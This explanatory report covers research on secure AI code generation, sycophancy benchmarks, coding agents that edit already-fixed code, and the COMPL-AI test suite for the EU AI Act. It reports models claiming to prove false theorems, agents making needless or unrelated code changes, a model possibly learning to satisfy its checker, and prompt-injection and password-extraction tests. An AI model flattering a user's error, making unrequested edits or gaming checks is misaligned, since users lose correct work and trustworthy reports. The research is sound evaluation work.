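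The gains mostly did not carry over to types of weakness absent from the training data. On those, Mistral-7B improved from 57.7 to 67.4 percent, but two models barely changed and StarCoder-1B fell from 61.4 to 57.4 percent. Jingxuan He and colleagues also state that SafeCoder gives no formal guarantee. CodeQL helped select the training examples and was also used to evaluate the models' code, so a model may partly have learned to write code that CodeQL accepts.

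Neither study checked whether the programs that passed CodeQL's analysis worked as intended, so a program that compiled but did nothing would also have passed.

### Testing whether a program works and resists attack

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests the same program for both correctness and security. Each task requires a model to write a backend, the part of a web application that runs on a server and answers users' requests. The 392 tasks cover 28 applications, each to be written in 14 programming frameworks.

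One of the applications is a calculator that receives an arithmetic expression and returns the result. The scoring goes as follows:

1. The model receives a precise specification and the name of a framework, and writes the whole program.
2. BaxBench starts the program in an isolated environment, sends it ordinary requests and checks the answers.
3. It then attacks the program, for example by sending a piece of code in place of the expression. For some applications it also searches the stored data for unprotected passwords.

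The program counts as working if it passes every ordinary test, and as both working and secure if, in addition, no attack succeeds. The easiest way to write the calculator is to let the programming language evaluate whatever the user sends. This gives correct results but also runs any code an attacker sends, so the program would count as working but not as secure.

Both scores are necessary. If only security counted, a server that rejected every request could score very well. If there were only a combined score, nobody could tell whether a model's programs failed to work or worked but were insecure. The two scores also rank models differently. Among the 11 models that Vero and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o1 wrote the highest share of working programs, 60 percent, but only about 29 percent of its programs both worked and were secure. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest combined score, at 35 percent.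 Across the models, attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs.

Telling a model to follow good security practice helped the three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but made little difference to the others. Listing the exact weaknesses to avoid helped more, but the models generally produced fewer working programs. A real developer would also rarely have such a list.

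Vero and colleagues describe their security score as an upper bound, because a program that withstands every attempted exploit may still have a flaw that none of them targeted.

Benchmarks like this become outdated quickly because models improve and the published tasks can end up in their training data. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), accepted at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, uses language models to write new tasks. GPT-5 invents an application and writes the ordinary tests and the attacks, while several models write sample programs to try them on. The system keeps an attack only if it succeeds against a vulnerable version of a program and fails against a repaired one. Generating a new application takes about two hours and costs less than four dollars. A person then spends about 15 minutes checking it, compared with three hours to build one by hand.

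To check the quality of the generated tests, the researchers generated new tests for BaxBench's own 28 applications. The old and new tests agreed on whether a program worked in 80.9 percent of cases, and the disagreements revealed two faulty tests in the original. The new attacks marked more than twice as many programs as insecure as the human-written ones did. A manual check of all 71 new attacks for false alarms found only one that was unsound. Among 2,227 working programs, the new attacks failed to break 164 that the human-written ones had broken, mostly because they did not look for passwords stored as plain text.

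The researchers then built AutoBaxBench, a set of 40 new applications. The table shows the best scores on each set. The scores in the first row are from two models, o1 and o3-mini, and all the others are from Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

| Test set | Working (%) | Working and secure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BaxBench, early 2025 | 60 | 35 |
| BaxBench, later evaluation | 81 | 60 |
| AutoBaxBench, easy | 81 | 36 |
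| AutoBaxBench, medium | 84 | 40 |
| AutoBaxBench, hard | 83 | 25 |

Newer models clearly write more programs that work. It is harder to say how much safer those programs are, because the later evaluation left out attacks that exhaust a server's memory or computing power. Von Arx and colleagues had found many of these attacks unfair because they tested limits that the specification never mentioned. Leaving them out may explain some of the rise from 35 to 60 percent. Claude 4.5 Sonnet dates from 2025, so its scores don't show what the best models can do now.

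A model might have an advantage on a test it wrote. Von Arx and colleagues built another 40 applications with different models and found no systematic bias of this kind. The models ranked in nearly the same order on both sets.

In other experiments, the lab found that attackers can forge or remove text watermarks, which bears on the AI Act's requirement to mark machine-written text. It also found that compressing a model, which people do to run it on cheaper hardware, can expose harmful behaviour that was hidden in the original.

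### False theorems and bugs already fixed

A model can also do damage without an attacker, by going along with a user's mistake. Researchers call this sycophancy. *BrokenMath* (Ivo Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tested it by asking models to prove false theorems.

The researchers started with more than 600 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2025. A language model used the official solutions to turn each problem into a plausible but false statement, and a former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist improved the wording and removed weak examples. In one case, the original task was to prove that a certain polynomial has a non-real root, and the altered task was to prove that all its roots are real. The final set has 504 problems.

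Of the ten models tested, GPT-5 did best, but it still claimed to prove 29.0 percent of the false statements. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so for 70.2 percent. Another language model judged the answers and agreed with human judgements on 95 percent of a sample of 250.

Some of these failures may be mathematical errors rather than sycophancy. On the problems that required a proof, GPT-5 accepted 47.7 percent of the false versions when it could not solve the original, and 21.5 percent when it could. The second figure is better evidence of sycophancy, because in those cases the model had shown it could handle the mathematics. Telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the statement first cut its rate by 34.1 percentage points, which also suggests that the model could often have caught the error. Extra training on good examples helped much less, lowering one small model's rate from 55.6 to 51.0 percent.

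The test is artificial because Petrov and colleagues deliberately made the false statements hard to spot, and users' ordinary mistakes may be easier to notice. They expect little contamination because the problems were newer than most models' training data and the false versions differ from anything online. That reasoning was sound for 2025 models but gets weaker with each new generation. They also acknowledge that competition problems may not show how models behave in research mathematics. The paper was a spotlight at ICML 2026, but its scores are for models from 2025.

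Coding agents, which edit and run software with little supervision, can make a similar mistake when a user reports a bug that no longer exists. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 real bug reports after applying the correct fix to each program. Agents could add tests or comments, but any other change to the code counted as a failure.

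In March 2026 the SRI Lab announced that agents try to "fix" correct code more than half the time. The paper, which followed in May, gives a range of 35 to 65 percent across five models, so the announcement overstates the rate for the best of them. The wording of the request strongly affected the results. The researchers also gave agents 150 programs with a faulty fix, where leaving the code unchanged was wrong. The table shows how often two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, made no change.

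| Instruction | Correct code: Sonnet 4.6 (%) | Correct code: GPT-5.4 mini (%) | Faulty fix: Sonnet 4.6 (%) | Faulty fix: GPT-5.4 mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0 | 60.5 | 70.7 | 77.3 |
| Edit the code to solve the issue | 56.5 | 36.5 | not reported | not reported |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5 | 47.5 | not reported | not reported |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5 | 88.5 | 81.3 | 93.6 |

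Gloaguen and colleagues attribute this to an "action bias", which they think comes from training on tasks that always require a change. Their records of Sonnet 4.6 support this explanation. Under the last two instructions, the model recognised at similar rates (79.5 and 81.0 percent of cases) that the bug was gone, but it left the code alone much more often when told that it could. Giving GPT-5.4 mini more computing time for reasoning made no significant difference.

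The results for faulty fixes complicate this explanation. Given only the bug report, both models left the code alone more often when it was still broken than when it was correct. The two sets of tasks differ in difficulty, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the agents also have trouble telling finished from unfinished work. Allowing them to do nothing then makes them miss more real bugs, and the researchers have no solution for this yet.

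The 200 tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark whose answers some models may have memorised. Gloaguen and colleagues argue that a memorised fix wouldn't help, because the correct answer is to change nothing. This is mostly convincing, although a model that remembered the fix might recognise it in the code and stop sooner. The study also doesn't show how much harm the extra edits do. Of the runs in which Sonnet 4.6 had only the bug report and failed, 47.1 percent included an edit that made no real difference to the program's behaviour, and 87.1 percent changed something unrelated to the report.

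Other experiments had similar results. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) used almost the same set-up, with 50 runs per model, and found needless edits in 60 to 90 percent of runs. It counted any submitted change as a failure, which may explain part of the higher rate. In November, *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) reported that agents asked to review a change without defects still usually edited the code. They made no edits when a separate checking tool found nothing to fix in the change.

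## COMPL-AI: turning the EU AI Act into measurable tests

The EU's AI Act requires some AI systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". It does not specify which level is appropriate or how to measure it. In October 2024 the SRI Lab, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI released COMPL-AI, which translates requirements like this one into tests for language models.

### What the Act requires, and when

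The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, which are those used in listed sensitive areas such as education, hiring and critical infrastructure. Their providers must manage risks, examine training data, keep records, make human oversight possible and ensure robustness and cybersecurity. The Act sets lighter duties for chatbots and systems that generate text or images, mainly to let people know that they are dealing with AI, and almost none for systems such as spam filters.

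Separate rules cover general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, mainly large language models, which can perform many different tasks. Their providers must document how the models work and how well they perform, and must have a policy for respecting copyright. The most capable GPAI models count as posing systemic risk, and their providers must also test them against attacks and protect them from intruders. Both sets of rules matter if a company builds a tool for ranking job applicants on top of a language model.

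The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. Those for GPAI models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026). Those for high-risk systems were due to follow a year later, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

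### From principles to tests

Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, start with Recital 27, a non-binding passage in the Act's preamble that lists seven ethical principles. They leave out accountability, which the Act mentions but does not define, and sort the Act's requirements under the other six. They derive 18 technical requirements this way, meaning properties of a model that they try to measure. Their 27 benchmarks cover 12 of these requirements.

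| Principle | Requirements with benchmarks | Requirements without benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None | None |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness and predictability; cyberattack resilience | Corrigibility |
| Privacy and data governance | Training data suitability; no copyright infringement; user privacy | None |
| Transparency | Capabilities and limitations; interpretability; disclosure of AI; traceability | Explainability; summary of risks; summary of evaluations; general description |
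| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Absence of bias; absence of discrimination | None |
| Social and environmental well-being | Harmful content | Environmental impact |

Four of the six requirements without benchmarks mostly involve documentation. For these, COMPL-AI provides forms for describing the model and calculating the energy used to train it, and compiles the other results into two summaries. The remaining two requirements, explainability and corrigibility, have no test. COMPL-AI derives no requirement from human oversight, because Guldimann and colleagues think it concerns society and whole systems rather than the model.

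The translation works best for cybersecurity. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter "their use, outputs or performance", and Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for GPAI models with systemic risk. Guldimann and colleagues derive a requirement called cyberattack resilience from these articles. They test the model on its own, so they consider only attacks that reach it as text, such as prompt injection, in which someone writes text that makes a model disregard its original instructions.

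COMPL-AI measures resilience to cyberattacks with two tests. TensorTrust comes from an online game in which players wrote about 126,000 attacks. The model has a secret password and may grant access only to someone who enters it. An attack succeeds if the model reveals the password or grants access without it, and the score is the share of attacks that fail. LLM RuLES gives the model rules to follow in 14 scenarios, such as keeping a secret or refereeing rock-paper-scissors, and counts the cases in which the model breaks none. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.657 on TensorTrust and 0.88 on LLM RuLES, so its score for cyberattack resilience is the average, 0.77.

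These tests clearly relate to Article 15, but they cover only part of it. The attacks come from a fixed collection, so a model that resists them may still fail against new ones. The score also doesn't reflect the rest of a real system, which might have a filter that catches injected text before the model receives it, or a badly protected server that lets an intruder bypass the model. Article 15 also doesn't specify whether resisting two attacks out of three is "appropriate".

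The link between Article 7 and corrigibility is much weaker. Article 7 covers changes to the list of high-risk uses, and one factor is whether "the outcome produced involving an AI system is easily corrigible or reversible". Here "corrigible" describes the outcome. A bank can reopen a wrongly refused loan application, for example, but nobody can reverse a fatal medical error. In AI safety research, corrigibility usually means that a system lets people correct it or switch it off, and a system that is easy to switch off could still cause irreversible harm.

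Article 7 also guides the people who amend the list of high-risk systems, and does not directly require providers to make anything corrigible. Guldimann and colleagues argue that providers should still care, because poor corrigibility could help put their system on that list. They have no test for it, because the term lacks a clear technical definition and corrigibility depends on more than the model.

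Articles 13 and 14 require that the people who use or oversee a high-risk system can interpret its output. For this requirement, COMPL-AI measures calibration, which is related to interpretability but easier to measure. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model is 80 percent confident in each of 100 answers, about 80 should be right. Good calibration helps a user decide how far to trust an answer, but it doesn't explain how the model reached it. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that calibration captures only part of interpretability.

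"Robustness" is also a much weaker claim in COMPL-AI than in the lab's proofs. One of the five robustness benchmarks alters 500 multiple-choice questions in ten ways, such as adding typos or changing the dialect, then divides the model's accuracy on the altered questions by its accuracy on the originals. Mistral-7B scored 0.98. Unlike a certificate of robustness, this score covers only the changes the researchers tried.

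### The 2024 results

Guldimann and colleagues tested nine open models and three closed ones, all of which newer models have since overtaken. The table shows six of the 12. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Model | Robustness and safety | Privacy and data | Transparency | Fairness and diversity | Well-being | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
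| Claude 3 Opus | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3-70B | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Yi-34B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.72 |

The overall score is the plain average of the other five:

- GPT-4 Turbo: (0.83 + 1.00 + 0.71 + 0.68 + 0.98) / 5 = 0.84
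- Mistral-7B: (0.40 + 0.99 + 0.61 + 0.64 + 0.98) / 5 = 0.72

The privacy column raises both totals but provides very little information about either model. Without it, GPT-4 Turbo would score 0.80 and Mistral-7B 0.66. The copyright test gives a model the beginnings of passages from well-known books and checks whether it continues them almost word for word. The privacy test gives it a person's name and checks whether it produces the right email address. The researchers had to guess which books and addresses to try because they didn't know what most of the models had trained on, and they call these benchmarks "largely ineffective".

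The privacy test also checks only for memorised data, so it misses a model's ability to infer personal details, which Staab and colleagues had demonstrated a year earlier. Robin Staab and Mark Vero worked on both papers.

By contrast, all 12 models scored 0 on traceability, because none came with a tool for detecting its watermark. Article 50 requires providers of systems that generate text to mark it so that software can recognise it. COMPL-AI tests the provider's detection tool by measuring how often it recognises marked text, how often it wrongly flags other text, and whether the mark survives paraphrasing.

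Guldimann and colleagues conclude that no model used a watermark, but in a note beside the results they write only that the models "expose no watermark implementations that could be benchmarked". A model would also score 0 if it had a watermark but its provider kept the detector private. The zeros did not mean that anyone had broken the law, because the marking duty was not due to begin until August 2026 under the Act's original timetable. A higher score would not have proved compliance either, because the lab has shown that attackers can remove or forge text watermarks.

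GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.89 for capabilities, 0.98 for interpretability and 0.97 for disclosing that it is an AI, which average 0.95, but the zero for traceability lowers its transparency score to 0.71. The zero may also explain a discrepancy in the published figures. *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?*, a summary on the education site DeepLearning.AI, noted that the online reports for individual models gave different totals from the paper, with 0.89 for both GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Leaving out traceability produces 0.89 for both.

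The scores on individual requirements are more informative than the totals. Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen1.5-72B did fairly well on capabilities (0.68 and 0.71). But Mixtral had the second-lowest score for cyberattack resilience (0.32), while Qwen came last on interpretability (0.61) and third from last on disclosing that it is an AI (0.73). These rankings come from the paper's tables, which contradict its text in two places. The results support the researchers' argument that developers who concentrate on capabilities can neglect the Act's other requirements.

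Even a score for one requirement can average very different results. Mistral-7B's 0.51 for absence of discrimination is the average of 1.00 on one test and 0.02 on another. The first checks whether the model's judgements of people's income depend on their sex, and a model that gave everyone the same answer would score 1.00. The second checks whether its recommendations stay the same for people with different protected characteristics, and Mistral-7B's almost never did.

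### What a score can and cannot tell a regulator

Guldimann and colleagues use plain averages because the Act does not rank its requirements. However, weighting the principles equally gives the requirements unequal weights. Harmful content makes up a fifth of the total because it is the only scored requirement under its principle, while traceability makes up a twentieth because it shares its principle with three others. Guldimann and colleagues also report totals that average the requirements directly. On that measure, Mixtral scores 0.69 and Yi-34B scores 0.68, whereas Yi-34B is ahead in the table above.

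Some totals are also based on fewer tests than others, because COMPL-AI leaves missing results out of the average. Claude 3 Opus has no interpretability score, and its robustness score comes from only two of the five benchmarks. Some capability scores for the closed models come from the developers' own reports.

The Act often regulates whole systems, while COMPL-AI tests only the models inside them. For the disclosure requirement, it asks a model 74 questions to see whether it will deny being human. Yi-34B denied it only 36 percent of the time. But Article 50 requires the provider to design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI, and a clear label on the chat window might achieve that whatever the model answers. Testing can still help a company choose a model to build on, but it can't show that the finished product complies.

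COMPL-AI has no pass mark, and Guldimann and colleagues say they cannot turn its scores into conclusions about compliance until official standards exist. They did conclude that none of the 12 models complied with the Act, but mainly because the providers had disclosed too little about their training and data. Press coverage blurred the distinction between low scores and non-compliance. Reuters' *Exclusive-EU AI Act checker reveals Big Tech's compliance pitfalls* (2024) reported that some prominent models were "falling short of European regulations" on cybersecurity and discriminatory output, although the duties for GPAI models would not apply for more than nine months.

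Anyone who uses COMPL-AI to approve a product therefore has to choose a threshold. In *VERA*, Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026) describe a dashboard that is based on COMPL-AI's requirements and supports reviews at the French bank BNP Paribas. It divides scores into bands using cutoffs of 0.40 and 0.70, and they call these cutoffs policy choices rather than properties of the Act. The dashboard also has its own headline score, a weighted average of cyberattack resilience, harmful content, privacy and robustness.

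In a trial with four models, two of those four components did not depend on the model. Robustness was 1.000 every time because the dashboard had used a simplified check, and privacy was 0.728 every time because the scan examined invented bank documents. Together they made up more than half of each total score. Quériaux and colleagues report this, and the dashboard flags the simplified check, but a manager who looked only at the total score would not know.

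Tao and colleagues compared COMPL-AI with 11 other tools for checking compliance, most of them questionnaires. The questionnaires rely on what users say about their own systems, whereas COMPL-AI's scores come from tests. But COMPL-AI does not help a company find out whether its system is banned or high-risk, and does not cover duties such as record-keeping and registration. Tao and colleagues warn that relying on the current tools may create "a false sense of compliance".

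Tao and colleagues credit COMPL-AI with covering Article 14, on human oversight, although it has no benchmark for whether people can oversee or stop a system. COMPL-AI uses part of that article to justify its interpretability tests, so "covering" an article can mean addressing only one sentence of it. Tao and colleagues also started their comparison from COMPL-AI's own selection of articles, which probably favours COMPL-AI.

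*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites other critics who argue that measuring compliance properly may be difficult or even impossible without agreed benchmarks for concepts such as bias and interpretability. Guldimann and colleagues partly agree. They admit that they chose a few benchmarks for each requirement instead of testing any requirement in depth, and that their suite inherits the flaws of those benchmarks.

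### Risks that common benchmarks miss

The Code of Practice for GPAI models, published in July 2025, describes how providers can meet their duties. Its safety and security chapter covers systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and loss of control over an AI system. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined whether widely used benchmarks test for these risks.

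They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label each question with the capabilities and "propensities" (behavioural tendencies) it tested, from the Code's list of 13 capabilities and nine propensities. On a sample of 597 questions labelled by experts, the model's agreement with the experts, corrected for chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect agreement.

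More than 100,000 questions concerned a model's tendency to state falsehoods, and about 56,000 concerned discriminatory bias. Only 31 tested offensive cyber skills, and five tested autonomy. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research on its own, which are the capabilities most closely connected with loss of control.

This criticism applies to COMPL-AI only indirectly, since Prandi and colleagues studied individual benchmarks, not the suite. But the 2024 suite includes three of the six benchmarks (MMLU, BBQ and TruthfulQA), and none of its others was designed to test those three capabilities either. The suite's lack of any requirement for human oversight therefore matters more for the most powerful models. A model could score well on every COMPL-AI benchmark without anyone having checked whether it can hide its actions from the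 people supervising it.

Tests for such abilities do exist, despite the zeros. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks and specialised safety tests, including SecureBio, which their own survey lists as used by OpenAI and Anthropic. They also counted hallucination questions generously, treating many ordinary knowledge questions as tests for false statements. Their narrower main conclusion, that public benchmarks like these are not enough on their own to assess systemic risk, is well supported.

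### Reception, commercial interests and the new version

In Sciena's *How law-abiding is AI?*, Vechev called the Act an important step towards responsible and trustworthy AI, but said that the lack of a precise technical interpretation made it hard to build compliant models and to check whether models comply. He also argued that COMPL-AI's method could work for similar laws elsewhere.

European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier welcomed COMPL-AI as "a first step in translating the EU AI Act into technical requirements", according to INSAIT's launch statement (2024). In the same statement, INSAIT offered COMPL-AI as a starting point to the groups working on the Code of Practice. The researchers also sent their results to the EU AI Office, which helps enforce the Act. None of this establishes that the Code's drafters used their work. Quériaux and colleagues point out that COMPL-AI is also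 not part of the harmonised standards, the Act's official technical standards. Guldimann and colleagues themselves state that it is not official auditing software and that nobody should treat its results as legally binding.

LatticeFlow AI has a commercial interest in the project. By the launch, it had raised more than 14 million dollars in venture funding, and it sells tools for finding problems in training data and helps companies meet safety requirements, according to SiliconANGLE's *LatticeFlow releases framework for checking LLMs’ compliance with the EU AI Act* (2024). Its market is likely to grow as regulators and companies rely more on technical tests. Publishing the code under an open licence reduces the risk of biased scores, because outsiders can rerun the tests and criticise the choice of benchmarks. However, the company still has an interest in persuading people that benchmarks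 are a good way to assess compliance.

Guldimann and colleagues wrote that they aimed to help providers assess their own models, not to present a public leaderboard, but LatticeFlow hosts one. In September 2025, the file history of LatticeFlow's *compl-ai-board* showed no new results for about nine months. INSAIT and LatticeFlow also used COMPL-AI to assess models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found that these models produced less toxic content than the Llama and Qwen models they were based on.

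The developers have since rebuilt the software on Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. By March 2026, ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI were warning on the *COMPL-AI* project page against comparing old and new scores directly, even on the same benchmark. The new version replaces some easy tests with harder ones, such as Humanity's Last Exam (a set of expert-written questions), and adds the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

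The page listed 27 benchmarks, nine of them for capabilities, up from five in the original suite. It listed none for privacy, copyright, training data or watermarks. Dropping the privacy and copyright tests removes the near-perfect scores that inflated the old totals, but leaves one principle entirely unmeasured. The developers described the update as unfinished and planned to add tests for the Code of Practice's safety and security chapter.
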